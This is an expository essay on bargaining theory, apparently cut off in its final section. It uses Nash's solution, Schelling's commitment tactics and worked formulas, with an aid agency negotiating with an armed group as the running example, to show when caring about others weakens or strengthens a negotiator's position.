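# Whether altruistic preferences weaken or strengthen a party's bargaining position

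## Bargaining positions and altruistic preferences: the basic terms

Bargaining theory, a branch of economics and game theory, studies parties who would all gain from an agreement but want different terms. Its standard models assume that each party cares only about its own payoff. Many real negotiators also care about other people, such as relatives, employees, fellow citizens, or strangers whom the agreement will affect. A party has an *altruistic preference* when it values someone else's welfare as an end in itself. Such a preference can improve or worsen the terms the party gets.

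Suppose an aid agency deals with an armed group that controls the only road into a valley. The group seizes a villager and demands money, and the agency's negotiator, who has never met the villager, pays. A week later the group offers the agency a low toll on the road if the group can take part of the food meant for the villages. The negotiator refuses, and would refuse however low the toll. The group would rather collect a toll than guard an empty road, so it drops the condition. Concern for strangers cost the agency money in the first week, but in the second it kept the agency from accepting terms that an indifferent negotiator might well have accepted, and the group gave way.

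In this example, the armed group is the agency's *counterpart*, the party on the other side of the bargain. The villagers are *third parties*, people who are affected by the bargain but have no say in it.

### What each side can fall back on

In *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, Muthoo (2000) starts with the sale of a house. Aruna will sell for no less than £50,000, and Mohan will pay no more than £70,000. These limits are their *reservation values*, the worst terms each would accept rather than have no deal. Any price between these limits leaves both of them better off, so the bargaining range is £50,000 to £70,000, and the £20,000 difference is the surplus they have to divide. If the two are equally impatient to settle, Muthoo expects them to split the surplus equally and trade at £60,000.

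The *disagreement point* is what each side gets if they reach no agreement. Here Aruna keeps her house and Mohan keeps his money. A party with better prospects without a deal can demand more from one, and Muthoo shows this by adding a small daily chance that the housing market picks up and ends their dealings. If it does, Aruna would sell to someone else at a profit of £3,000, and Mohan would find another house on which he gains £7,000. Aruna now has no reason to accept less than £53,000, nor Mohan to pay more than £63,000. The surplus shrinks to £10,000, and an equal split of it puts the price at £58,000. Mohan pays £2,000 less than before because he would now gain more than Aruna from a breakdown.

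A party's *bargaining position* is the terms it can expect to obtain. It is usually measured by the party's *material share*, the money or resources it gets, excluding any satisfaction it takes in how others fare. Bargaining position depends on more than what each party would have without a deal. Impatience can weaken it. In Muthoo's example, the price is £69,000 when the buyer, Mohan, is desperate for a house and the seller, Aruna, is in no hurry. A party can also gain by commitment, a visible step that removes or penalises its own option to back down.

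### The Nash solution for selfish parties

Why should equals split the surplus equally? The mathematician John Nash gave the classic answer. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, described every possible agreement by its utility to each side, a number that expresses how strongly that side prefers it. He then set out conditions for a reasonable outcome:

- No other available agreement would make both sides better off.
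- If the two sides' situations are symmetrical, their gains are equal. Nash took this to express equal bargaining skill.
- Removing options that the parties would not have chosen anyway changes nothing.
- The units in which each side's utility happens to be measured make no difference.

Only one outcome meets all of these conditions. It is the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over disagreement:

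(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are the utilities of the agreement and d₁ and d₂ the utilities of having none.

If two selfish parties divide 1 unit of money and get nothing without a deal, a share of x for one leaves 1 − x for the other, and the product of their gains is x(1 − x). A split of 0.8 and 0.2 gives 0.16, a split of 0.6 and 0.4 gives 0.24, and an equal split gives the maximum, 0.25. If the parties would instead get d₁ and d₂ without a deal, the first one's share becomes ½ + (d₁ − d₂)/2. A party that would get 0.2 without a deal therefore gets 0.6 if its counterpart would get nothing.

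The economist Ariel Rubinstein reached the same result in 1982 by modelling the haggling itself. As Rasmusen (2020) explains in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, the parties take turns proposing a split, and each refusal causes a delay that shrinks the prize. The first proposer offers the other party just enough to make waiting pointless and keeps slightly more than half. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) proved in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* that the outcome approaches Nash's as the pressure to settle becomes negligible, which means an equal split if the two parties are equally patient.

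The Nash solution depends on each party's satisfaction, or utility, and money matters only through its effect on utility. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, but this does not mean Bill did better, because their utility scales have no common unit. The solution gives the parties equal gains in money only when they can pay each other and each values money in proportion to its amount. A party that cares about its counterpart also gets satisfaction from the counterpart's money, so the equal-gains result does not automatically apply to it.

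### Writing concern for others into utility

The simplest way to describe an altruist is to add a term to its utility:

U = x + αw

Here x is the party's own material payoff, w is the other's welfare in the same units, and α is the *altruistic weight*, which is how much a unit of the other's welfare counts relative to a unit of the party's own payoff. With α = 0.5, a pound for the other is worth fifty pence to the party. *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments* (Levine, 1998) calls a player altruistic if their coefficient is positive, selfish if it is zero and spiteful if it is negative. It also keeps the coefficient between −1 and 1, so that nobody cares more about another player than about themselves. This limit is reasonable for strangers in a laboratory but much less so for a parent, who may care more about their child than about themselves.

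Levine treats the straight-line form as an approximation for small stakes. The form also requires units of welfare that can be compared between people. Neither condition fits a kidnapping well. Levine also found that a fixed weight could not account for how people play a simple bargaining game, so he let the weight rise with how altruistic the other player appears to be. The fixed α is still useful because it shows the effect of caring separately from whether the other side deserves it.

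Nash considered only cases in which neither side can affect the other's well-being without its consent. This condition can fail when α is positive, because the counterpart can then affect the negotiator's well-being through what it does to third parties. The armed group, for example, can seize a villager without the agency's consent, which makes a negotiator who cares about the villager worse off but would not affect a selfish one.

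### Whom and what a party cares about

Altruism is one of the *other-regarding preferences*, which also include spite and dislike of inequality. In ordinary speech, people use "caring" to describe several of these preferences and some motives outside this class, all of which lead to different behavior in bargaining.

The effect of altruism on a party's bargaining position depends a good deal on whether the concern is for the counterpart or for a third party. Levine suggested an experiment that illustrates this, based on the ultimatum game. One player proposes a division of, say, $10, and the other accepts or rejects it. After a rejection neither gets anything, and in Levine's version any money the players fail to collect goes to a bystander. Suppose the responder puts a weight of 0.4 on the bystander's money and none on the proposer's. Rejection is then worth 0.4 × $10 = $4 to her, so she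 turns down every offer below $4. If she instead puts that weight on the proposer's money and none on the bystander's, rejection is worth nothing to her, and she accepts even a single cent. She also accepts any offer if she gives both of them a weight of 0.4, since a rejection would only move the proposer's money to the bystander and lose her own. The same strength of feeling can therefore give her a reservation value of $4 or of practically nothing.

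Someone who dislikes inequality cares about a gap. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, wrote the two-person case as follows, with the letters changed here to keep α for altruism:

U = x − a × max(y − x, 0) − b × max(x − y, 0)

The party receives x and the other party receives y. The coefficient a measures how much the party minds being behind, and b measures how much it minds being ahead. A person who is ahead and has b = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other party. A person who is behind and has a = 4 would give up a dollar to take $1.25 from the other party, which no altruist would do. In the ordinary ultimatum game, with no bystander, this person rejects any share below a/(1 + 2a), which is four ninths of the money.

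Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, pooled 289 estimates from 40 articles and found an average of 0.467 for a and 0.331 for b. An ultimatum responder with the average a would refuse any offer under about 24 per cent of the total. But 57 of the 145 estimates of a were zero or negative, so aversion to being behind is far from universal. Estimates from strategic games, the kind closest to bargaining, showed more dislike of being behind and less dislike of being ahead than estimates from choices that people made alone.

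Fehr and Schmidt call their inequality aversion "self-centered" because the party compares itself with each other person but does not mind gaps among the others. A negotiator of this type would lose no utility from the gap between the armed group and the villagers, even if the group grew rich at the villagers' expense. This kind of inequality aversion therefore cannot represent concern for third parties.

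Satisfaction from giving is another separate motive. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, called it "warm glow" and argued that donors may act from it, or from guilt or social pressure, as well as from altruism. A pure altruist who wants the villager freed is just as content if another agency pays, but a negotiator moved only by warm glow gets nothing from a rescue that others pay for.

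*Why Do People Give?* (Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie, 2014) compares the strength of altruism and warm glow as motives for giving. The experimenters paired each participant with a child whose house had suffered a serious fire, and the participant could give money to buy the child books. The experimenters were the only other donors. When they took a dollar from the participant's budget and gave it to the child themselves, a pure altruist would have given exactly one dollar less. Participants cut their gifts by 97 cents when the experimenters were giving little and by 82 cents when they were giving a lot. Warm glow was estimated to be less than one-twentieth as strong as altruism. The paper does not extend this result to every kind of charity, and one identified child in evident need is perhaps the setting most favourable to altruism, though it is also rather like the setting of a ransom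 demand.

Finally, a party may follow a rule against doing harm, which philosophers call a constraint. Unlike a weight on other people's welfare, a constraint cannot be outweighed by gains. Suppose the group's condition about the food would cost the villagers 80 units of welfare, and the negotiator's α is 0.5. The harm then counts for 40, and a large enough cut in the toll would buy her agreement. Under a constraint, no cut would be large enough. But a constraint on her own conduct does not oblige her to prevent harm by others, so a negotiator with the rule and no altruism would reject the food deal and also decline to pay the ransom. The negotiator in the opening example paid the ransom and refused the food deal at any price. A moderate α explains the payment, but to explain the refusal she needs either an enormous α or a rule in addition to the moderate one.

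### Three measures of success

How well the agency did depends on whether one measures its material share, its own utility (which includes its concern for the villager), or the villager's welfare. Suppose the group demands 30, the villager would lose 80 if the agency refused, payment brings the villager home unharmed, and α is again 0.5.

| Outcome | Agency's money | Villager's welfare | Agency's utility |
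|---|---|---|---|
| No kidnapping | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kidnapping, agency pays | −30 | 0 | −30 |
| Kidnapping, agency refuses | 0 | −80 | −40 |

The agency's reservation value is a ransom of 40, so paying 30 leaves it better off than refusing, though worse off than if nobody had taken the villager. With an α of 0.3, its reservation value would be 24, and it would refuse. Losing money does not by itself make the payment a mistake, and whether it counts as a success depends on which alternative it is compared with.

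Utility also cannot show whether a party would be better off with different preferences, because it ranks outcomes by the preferences the party already has. A selfish negotiator who ignored the demand would score 0 on a selfish scale, while the altruist scores −30 on an altruistic one. On the altruist's scale, however, ignoring the demand scores −40. Material share can be compared between negotiators who want different things, but it leaves out what happens to the villager, which may be most of what an altruist cares about in the bargain.

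## Schelling's claim that weakness can be strength

In Muthoo's house sale, Aruna and Mohan enter the negotiation with fixed limits on what they will accept. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the American economist Thomas Schelling argued that a party can change its own limit and may get better terms by leaving itself fewer options. He put this as a paradox: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

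Schelling reasons that at any price inside the bargaining range, at least one side would accept a slightly worse price rather than lose the deal, and the other side knows it. A party concedes because it expects that the other will not. Intelligence, money and physical strength therefore don't guarantee an advantage, and a party that plainly cannot retreat may do better than one that has all three.

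In his short 1993 memoir, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school from reviews of the founding book of game theory, which he had not read. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, starting with the Marshall Plan, the American programme to rebuild Europe after the Second World War. According to *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self* (Fontaine, 2024), these talks among allies motivated the essay more than the conflict with the Soviet Union did. This helps explain why some of the weak parties in the essay are governments that want aid from a richer ally.

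### The $16,000 bet

A house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer wants to pay only $16,000. If he says he will go no higher, the seller won't believe him, because he would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. If he likes the house because it is near his business, he could move the business and make his claim true. But he would then be paying $16,000 for a house worth only $16,000 to him, which leaves him no better off than if he had paid $20,000 before the move.

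Schelling's solution is a bet. The buyer makes an enforceable agreement with an outsider to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. At any price p above $16,000, his gain is now

20,000 − p − 5,000 = 15,000 − p

which is always negative. At $19,000 he would be $4,000 worse off than if he had bought nothing. His reservation value really has dropped from $20,000 to $16,000, and a seller who prefers $16,000 to keeping the house has to accept it. The bet costs the buyer nothing, since he never has to pay the forfeit.

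To hold the price at $16,000, the forfeit must be at least $4,000, which is the buyer's whole gain at that price. With a forfeit of $1,000, the buyer would still gain from any price below $19,000, so the seller could hold out for nearly that much.

The scheme can still fail if the seller is angry enough to keep the house out of spite. She may also offer the outsider a small sum to cancel the bet, threatening to sell for $16,000 otherwise. He would get nothing from a sale at that price, so he has good reason to accept. A commitment made to another person is therefore weaker when that person is easy to reach and persuade.

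Union leaders can bind themselves without a contract by raising their members' expectations. Suppose they want a wage of $2 and expect management to offer $1.60. Before the talks, they convince their members that the firm can afford $2, and perhaps that only incompetent negotiators would settle for much less. The leaders then can't accept $1.60 even if they want to, because the members would revolt or replace them. Management now faces a strike that the leaders have given up the power to prevent. Schelling called this only a plausible purpose of raising expectations this way, since an observer can seldom tell a calculated tactic from an instinctive one.

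Schelling compared these cases to the "last clear chance", a doctrine in accident law. Two people heading for an accident may lose the ability to prevent it at different moments, and the one who keeps it longer has the last clear chance. If one driver speeds up until he cannot stop, and the other driver sees this, the other has to yield. Similarly, a bargainer who makes a commitment deliberately gives up his power to avoid a breakdown and leaves the decision to his counterpart.

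### Why a commitment must be visible and come first

If the seller never hears about the bet, she will keep asking for $19,000. The buyer must then either lose the house or pay $24,000, including the forfeit. A secret commitment can only hurt the buyer, because it changes what he will do without changing what the seller expects.

To isolate the effect of timing, Schelling imagined a society in which the words "cross my heart" bind a speaker absolutely. Whoever first names a price with these words wins, because the other side can only accept or refuse it. In his example, the price is $16,000 if the buyer speaks first and $19,000 if the seller does.

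Suppose the buyer and seller bargain by post, and each letter binds its writer once signed. Both may commit to incompatible prices before either letter arrives, and the sale then fails even though both wanted it. A party who cannot receive messages has an advantage if the other knows this, because no news can stop him from committing himself. Similarly, if only the known members of a sect treat a certain form of words as binding, they do better than everyone else. When a member uses those words to offer $16,000, the other side knows the offer is final, whereas an outsider who asks for $19,000 can still be bargained down. A negotiator with a well-known moral rule is in much the same position as a member of the sect.

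Few real commitments are as clear as this. A party may misjudge how far the other can move and commit itself to terms the other cannot accept. Fontaine adds that the tactic requires a counterpart who wants to negotiate. Allies usually do, but an enemy may prefer to settle the matter another way.

Game theorists in the 1950s paid little attention to timing and information. Myerson (2009) notes in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that most of them used models showing only what each group of players could secure by cooperating. Reinhard Selten, who later helped to change this, remarked in 1964 that the cooperative approach had assumed away the problem of how people commit themselves to threats and promises.

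### Two kinds of weakness

"Weakness" can mean that a party is unable to concede, as the union leaders are, or that it is sensitive to harm, which gives its counterpart something to threaten it with. Being unable to concede helps a bargainer, provided the other side can still give way, but sensitivity to harm usually weakens its position.

One of Schelling's abstract games shows how a change that looks bad for a player can strengthen his position. A player called North wants to make a move that benefits him at East's expense. East threatens to respond in a way that would damage them both. If North believes the threat, he stays where he is, because staying put is better for him than mutual damage. Schelling then makes staying put worse for North than the mutual damage. North would now move whatever East threatened, so East has no reason to make the threat, and North gets what he wanted.

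What decides the matter is how giving in compares with defiance, and altruism can affect both. Suppose that giving in costs a party c and costs third parties G, while defiance costs the party m and third parties D if the counterpart carries out its threat. A party with altruistic weight α that expects the counterpart to do so gives in when

c + αG < m + αD, or equivalently c − m < α(D − G)

A more altruistic party (higher α) is easier to coerce if third parties lose more when it defies a threat than when it gives in (D > G), and harder to coerce if they lose more when it gives in (G > D).

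The aid agency and the armed group illustrate both cases. The first row below is the earlier ransom demand. In the second, the group has taken an agency car worth 30 and will return it if the agency reveals where the villagers hide their grain. In the third, the group will open the road for a toll of 12 and part of the villagers' food.

| Demand | Cost of giving in (agency, villagers) | Cost of defiance (agency, villagers) | Agency gives in if |
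|---|---|---|---|
| Ransom for a villager | 30, 0 | 0, 80 | α is above 0.375 |
| Location of the grain | 0, 80 | 30, 0 | α is below 0.375 |
| Toll and part of the food | 12, 80 | 20, 200 | α is zero or more |

With an α of 0.5, the agency pays the ransom and keeps the grain secret. A selfish agency refuses to pay the ransom and gives away the grain to recover its car. The altruistic agency's feelings about the villagers are the same in both negotiations, but they make it sensitive to harm in the first and unable to concede in the second.

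Less obviously, a negotiator's concern for the villagers is a further reason to accept the food deal. Giving up some of the food harms them, but a closed road harms them more. With these numbers, she would refuse only if she had a rule against such deals or good grounds to think that the group would not keep the road closed.

A counterpart can often choose what to demand and what to threaten. If the armed group knows the agency's α, it will ask for ransoms and leave the grain alone. This gives an extortionist an advantage over an altruist that an ordinary buyer or seller lacks, because the buyer or seller has only one thing to bargain about.

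### Weak parties who rely on someone else's concern

Some of the weak parties in the essay succeed only because the other side cares what happens to them. In the best-known example, a man comes to the door and threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he is given $10. Schelling remarks that the man is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot.

Schelling used the story to show that a calculating person has trouble looking as obstinate as a truly obstinate one, and he did not discuss the householder's feelings. The threat depends on them all the same. If H is the harm the man would do himself and q is the chance that he means it, the householder pays when

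q × α × H > 10

Suppose H is 10,000 and the householder has an α of only 0.01 for this stranger. She then pays if she thinks the chance that he will carry out his threat is more than one in ten, and his bloodshot eyes raise her estimate. If her α is zero, she can refuse, unless she wants to avoid the mess and the police questions.

Union leaders can put pressure on a management that cares only about profit, because a strike costs the firm money, but the man on the porch has no similar way to pressure someone who is indifferent to him.

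Schelling made a similar point about governments. One that cannot collect taxes or control its balance of payments may receive aid that donors would refuse if it could manage its own resources. Once a country has lost the power to help itself, he wrote, the other "interested" party has no choice but to take on the cost. The donor's interest need not be altruistic. An American official in 1950 might have wanted to feed Europeans or to keep them from turning communist, and either motive would have made it hard to refuse aid. These examples therefore do not isolate the effect of altruism, but they do show that a party can profit from being helpless when another has a stake in its fate.

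A party can also make itself helpless on purpose. Arthur Smithies, an economist who studied the American federal budget, used the term "coercive deficiency" for a department's tactic of spending its yearly allocation so early that its need for more money becomes too urgent to refuse. The tactic would fail against a legislature that was content to let the work stop. One remedy Schelling mentions is to release the money in instalments, so that a department cannot spend it all at once.

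Schelling also advised donors to threaten small cuts in aid, which are easier to believe than a threat to end it altogether. Ending aid would hurt both sides so much that the recipient may doubt the donor would do it. If the donor reduces aid slightly each time the recipient misuses some of it, and never by enough to leave the recipient helpless, a few early cuts will show that more would follow. But the recipient has to be able to see the penalty. In 1950 the Economic Cooperation Administration, which ran the Marshall Plan, declared that it would give more to countries with sound policies and less to the rest. The policy was not very convincing, because the agency had not settled what each country would have received otherwise, so nobody could have checked whether it had rewarded or punished anyone.

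### Defences for the threatened

People cannot easily decide to stop caring about someone, and most would not want to. Most of the defences that Schelling proposes instead take away the threatened person's ability to give in, or the threatener's ability to reach him.

The best defence against a threat is to act before the other side can make it. Failing that, a party can commit itself to the act. A police officer who carries numbered tickets that he cannot erase can write down a car's licence number before he speaks to the driver, who then gains nothing by threatening him. At Yale, where Schelling taught, a rule prevented instructors from changing a grade once they had recorded it. The secret ballot similarly protects voters from coercion by leaving them unable to prove how they voted, though this also prevents them from selling their votes.

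A party can also protect itself by being unreachable. A racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer who is never at home, and a kidnapper cannot collect a ransom if he cannot contact the victim's friends and relatives. In a footnote, Schelling makes the "perhaps impractical" suggestion that the law require the immediate confinement of all interested friends and relatives when a kidnapping occurs. They would care about the victim as much as before, but the kidnapper would have nobody to bargain with. Pinker (1997), in *How the Mind Works*, adds that a father who fears his daughter will be kidnapped could give away his fortune, lobby for a law against paying ransoms, or break the hand he uses to sign cheques.

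These measures do not change the father's α. He deals with his sensitivity to harm by making himself unable to concede. As with the buyer's bet, he must act before the other side commits to its threat, and the other side must know what he has done. Schelling says that being out of town when the messenger arrives does no good if the threatener has already committed himself.

These defences carry a special risk for altruists because they can endanger someone else's life, rather than the altruist's own money or safety. If the kidnapper has not heard that the father gave away his money, he may take the daughter anyway, and the father then cannot pay the ransom. The father may decide that the risk to his daughter is too great. If he does commit himself to not paying and she is kidnapped, he will badly want to escape the commitment, and a kidnapper who foresees this may not believe it. A law against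 paying ransoms or a real lack of money is therefore more convincing than a vow.

### Dispositions as commitments

A person's character can sometimes take the place of a bet or a law. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, which reprints the essay, Schelling (1960) observed that threats often fail to control madmen and small children. The essay itself hints at the same idea. Someone might make a threat believable, even if carrying it out would hurt them, by pretending that their desire for revenge outweighs the harm. Schelling thought this option was probably most available to people who really are vengeful.

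Schelling returned to the subject in 1978 with a short article in the *American Economic Review*, "Altruism, Meanness, and Other Potentially Strategic Behaviors", in which he treated dispositions themselves as strategic. Being altruistic or mean can affect how other people treat a person, and so can benefit that person apart from what any single kind or nasty act achieves. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The Evolution of Morality and the Role of Commitment*, count the article among the sources of the theory that moral feelings exist because they let people commit themselves to behaviour that would otherwise be irrational.

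On this theory, being committed to unselfish action can benefit a person even though each unselfish act leaves her worse off. In the ultimatum game, a responder who is known to get angry at low offers will receive better ones, although she loses money whenever her anger leads her to reject one. In the trust game, one player can hand money to another, the sum grows, and the second player decides how much to return. Nobody would hand money to a second player they knew to be selfish, because he would keep it all, but they will hand it to one known to be honest. Akdeniz and van Veelen stress that honesty in the trust game can leave both players better off, whereas anger in the ultimatum game only secures a larger share of a fixed sum. They add that a disposition that harms the common good can evolve in the same way.

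None of this requires the person to be calculating. Zeckhauser (1989), in *Reflections on Thomas Schelling*, notes that Schelling allowed for players who accept worse payoffs out of ethics, self-respect or generosity, as well as for their reputation. A sincere disposition may work better than a calculated one, because the person has no secret plan to abandon it when it leads to a worse payoff.

People have their dispositions before they start to bargain, so the commitment is already in place. Showing it to the other party is harder, because anybody can claim to be honest or kind. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, gives the example of blushing. A blush that exposes a lie is embarrassing at the time, but a person who is known to blush has a great advantage in situations that require trust.

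Being easy to read has a disadvantage for an altruist that it does not have for an honest person. The aid agency wants the armed group to know how much it cares about the villagers when the group asks about the grain, so that the group will believe its refusal. But the agency would prefer the group not to know this when the group is deciding whether to kidnap someone. The buyer in Schelling's example could make a bet that applied to only one house, but the agency's reputation for caring affects every negotiation.

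## How the Nash bargaining model treats a party that cares about others

Schelling's examples show the direction in which concern for others can push a negotiation, and Nash's solution also gives the size of the effect. Suppose party A and its counterpart B can share a surplus of 1 in money, with A keeping x and B getting 1 − x. B is selfish, while A places an altruistic weight of α on B's share. Nash did not write about altruists, but his solution needs only each side's utility, and A's utility can include its concern for B. The solution is the x that maximises the product of the two parties' utility gains.

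There is a shortcut when utility rises in proportion to money. A's gain is zero at the lowest share it would accept, and grows steadily from there. B's gain is zero at the highest share it would let A have, and grows as A's share falls. The product of the gains is therefore proportional to

(x − lowest share A accepts) × (highest share B allows − x)

which is greatest halfway between the two limits. For two selfish parties with nothing to fall back on, the limits are 0 and 1, and A gets half. A's altruism moves A's own limit, and the outcome moves half as far.

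### Caring about the counterpart

Suppose the aid agency hires trucks from a village co-operative whose members it would like to help. The agency is A and the co-operative is B. A's utility from a deal is

x + α(1 − x) = α + (1 − α)x

and both sides get zero without one. The product of the gains is

[α + (1 − α)x] × (1 − x)

Setting its derivative to zero gives (1 − α)(1 − x) = α + (1 − α)x, and so

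x = (1 − 2α) / (2(1 − α))

With α = 0.25, A gets one third of the surplus instead of half.

An altruistic A would accept a share slightly below zero, in effect paying for B's gain. A's utility reaches zero at x = −α/(1 − α), which is −1/3 when α = 0.25. The Nash solution gives A one third, halfway between −1/3 and 1. Bolle and Otto (2016), in *Role-dependent Social Preferences*, call this lower limit a "psychological outside option" because it depends on the party's feelings as well as on the money it would have without a deal.

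A's share of the surplus falls to zero at α = 0.5, even though A still cares twice as much about its own money as about B's. For a higher α, the formula gives a negative share. If A can't be made to add money of its own, its share stays at zero.

A would rather avoid this loss, even though it cares about B. With α = 0.25, A gets a utility of 0.5 from one third of the money, but would get 0.625 from an even split. A gets less because B knows how much A wants a deal. An altruist who could pass for selfish would end up with more money and a higher utility.

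B's altruism, by contrast, raises A's share. If B puts the same weight on A's money as A puts on B's, the two limits move apart equally and the split is even again. Spite also helps A, up to a point. With an α of −0.25, A refuses any share below 0.2 and ends up with 0.6. In *Social Preferences or Moral Concerns* (2025), Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that a responder in their model of the ultimatum game rejects some positive offers if and only if she is spiteful to some degree. But spite has drawbacks, which Nash's solution leaves out because the parties in it always agree. Leroch, in *Rubinstein Bargaining with Other-Regarding Preferences*, modelled the bargaining process and found that parties who dislike each other's gains take longer to settle, reach less equal terms and are more likely to harm each other if they can.

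A's loss may come partly from Nash's way of choosing an outcome, not from altruism alone. In *Moral Preferences in Bargaining*, Juan-Bartroli and Karagözoğlu (2024) studied a simpler game in which both players make demands simultaneously and get nothing if the demands add up to more than the total. They proved that with altruists of this kind, every division that uses up all the money is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player would gain by changing their demand alone. If B demands two thirds, A does best to demand exactly one third, because a higher demand leaves both with nothing and a lower one leaves money that nobody gets. The same reasoning holds if B demands one third and A two thirds, so altruism doesn't rule out a good result for A in this game. It does remove one deadlock, in which two selfish players each demand everything, because an altruist facing such a demand would rather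 let the other player have the money.

The prediction that A's share falls therefore requires an assumption about how the parties settle on one of many possible divisions. Nash's solution provides one, and Rubinstein's alternating-offers game provides another. In the version of Rubinstein's game in *Bargaining Game with Altruistic and Spiteful Preferences*, a player's share also falls with their own altruism and rises with the other player's.

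### A threat against a third party

Now suppose the agency, A, is bargaining with the armed group, B, over how to divide the gains from opening the road. The group announces that it will burn the villagers' grain if the talks fail. The villagers would then lose h, and the group would lose c in fuel, men and forgone plunder. Nash's first paper excluded such threats, but his *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended the theory to situations where they matter.

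The threat changes only what happens without a deal. A would then have a utility of −αh, and B would have −c. The product of the gains becomes

(x + αh) × (1 − x + c)

Its derivative is zero when 1 − x + c = x + αh, so

x = (1 + c − αh) / 2

With α = 0.5, h = 0.6 and c = 0.1, the agency gets 0.40, halfway between the lowest share it would accept (−0.3) and the highest share the group would let it have (1.1).

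If the agency were selfish, the same threat would leave it with 0.55, more than it would have got with no threat. Burning the grain would hurt the group and not the agency, so a group that had committed to burning it would be more anxious than the agency to avoid a breakdown. The threat helps the group only if αh exceeds c, which with these numbers means α must be above one sixth.

The two sides reach a deal in every version of this example, so the villagers keep their grain. The terms of the deal still depend on the harm the villagers would suffer without one.

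### Concessions that hurt a third party

Suppose instead that the group makes no threat but spends its share on ammunition for raids. Every unit that the agency concedes then costs the villagers k. The agency's utility from a deal is x − αk(1 − x), and both sides get zero without one. The product is

[x − αk(1 − x)] × (1 − x)

and setting its derivative to zero gives

x = (1 + 2αk) / (2(1 + αk))

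With αk = 0.5, the agency gets two thirds of the surplus. It would refuse any share below αk/(1 + αk), here one third, because the harm to the villagers would outweigh the money. As αk rises, the agency's share approaches the whole surplus without reaching it.

This formula is the same as the one for an agency that cares about its counterpart, except that −αk replaces α. An agency that cares about the villagers therefore bargains exactly as if it were spiteful towards the group, even if it wishes the group no harm.

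The agency's concern for the villagers only partly protects them. If α is 0.5 and k is 1, they lose one third of a unit under this deal. They would have lost half a unit if the agency were selfish, because it would have conceded half, and they would have lost nothing without a deal. The agency still signs because its own share of two thirds outweighs the villagers' loss, which it counts at half weight.

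### A threat that would also hurt bystanders

The agency can make threats as well. Suppose it runs a clinic that treats both fighters and villagers, and it threatens to close the clinic if the talks fail. Closure would cost the group d and the villagers e, and would cost the agency no money. Without a deal, the agency's utility would be −αe and the group's −d, so the product is

(x + αe) × (1 − x + d)

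and the solution is

x = (1 + d − αe) / 2

With d = 0.4 and αe = 0.3, the agency gets 0.55, while a selfish agency with the same clinic would get 0.70. The altruist would get 0.50 without the threat, so the threat gains it 0.05, a quarter of the 0.20 that a selfish agency would gain. If αe were greater than d, the altruist would do better to make no threat.

### The general rule

| How the bargain affects those A cares about | Lowest share A accepts | Highest share B allows | A's share | Share of a selfish A |
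|---|---|---|---|---|
| B gains from whatever A concedes | −0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B will harm a third party if talks fail | −0.30 | 1.1 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Each concession harms a third party | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| A's own threat would harm bystanders | −0.30 | 1.4 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

Caring about others weakens A's bargaining position when failing to agree would hurt them, and strengthens it when conceding would hurt them. In the first row, failing to agree hurts B because B loses its share.

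Many real negotiations involve both kinds of harm. Let k be what third parties would lose if A conceded the entire surplus, with smaller concessions costing them proportionally less, and let D be what they would lose if the talks failed. A's utility from a deal is x − αk(1 − x), and its utility without one is −αD. The lowest share it accepts is therefore

α(k − D) / (1 + αk)

A's lowest share is above zero when k is greater than D, and below zero when D is greater. Suppose α is 0.5 and k is 1. When D is 0.4, A's lowest share rises to 0.2 and its outcome to 0.6. When D is 1.6, they fall to −0.2 and 0.4. In the group's earlier demand for a toll and part of the villagers' food, D was greater than k.

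A higher α magnifies the effect in either direction, but only a change in what the third parties stand to lose can turn a weakness into a strength.

### If the threats are uncertain

These results assume that both sides are certain to carry out their threats. In Nash's 1953 model, each side chooses a threat and is then bound by it. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, note that enforcing the threats is a problem in this one-off setting. They reach the same solution for parties who deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts, where enforcement is much less of a problem.

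If both sides think the group will burn the grain with probability q, the agency's share becomes

x = (1 + q(c − αh)) / 2

At q = 0.5 the agency gets 0.45 rather than 0.40. Once the talks have failed, the group has a reason not to burn the grain, because it would only lose c by doing so.

Doubt weakens the altruist's own threat more. A selfish agency loses nothing by closing the clinic, so the group may well believe its threat to do so. An altruistic agency would lose 0.3. If the group thinks there is a one in five chance that the altruistic agency would close the clinic, that agency's share is 0.51, so it gains almost nothing from the threat.

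Harm to people a party cares about can also weaken its bargaining position when no one has threatened that harm. If delay drives the parties to settle, as in Rubinstein's model, the relevant fallback is what each side has while the talks go on. An agency that cares about villagers is then weaker if they go hungry behind a closed road during the talks, even if the group never mentions them.

Laboratory experiments suggest that people respond to fallbacks somewhat less than Nash's solution implies. Bolle and Otto discuss an experiment by the economists Nejat Anbarci and Nick Feltovich, who gave one player a fallback of 25 to 45 per cent of the money and the other a fallback of 5 to 25 per cent. Under Nash's solution, the better-placed players would have averaged 60 per cent of the money, but they averaged about 57. Bolle and Otto think that people change their social preferences with their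 role and are more spiteful when they are the weaker party. Their calculation on this basis gives 53 per cent, which is too low. If they are right about the roles, a single α measured in one negotiation may not reliably predict how the same person behaves in the next.

### Altruism between spouses

The four calculations also assume that a unit of money is always worth the same to A, whoever has it and however much they already have. This is reasonable for small sums but fits a marriage badly, because the spouses share most of what they own, and one who has nearly everything may well want the next pound to go to the other.

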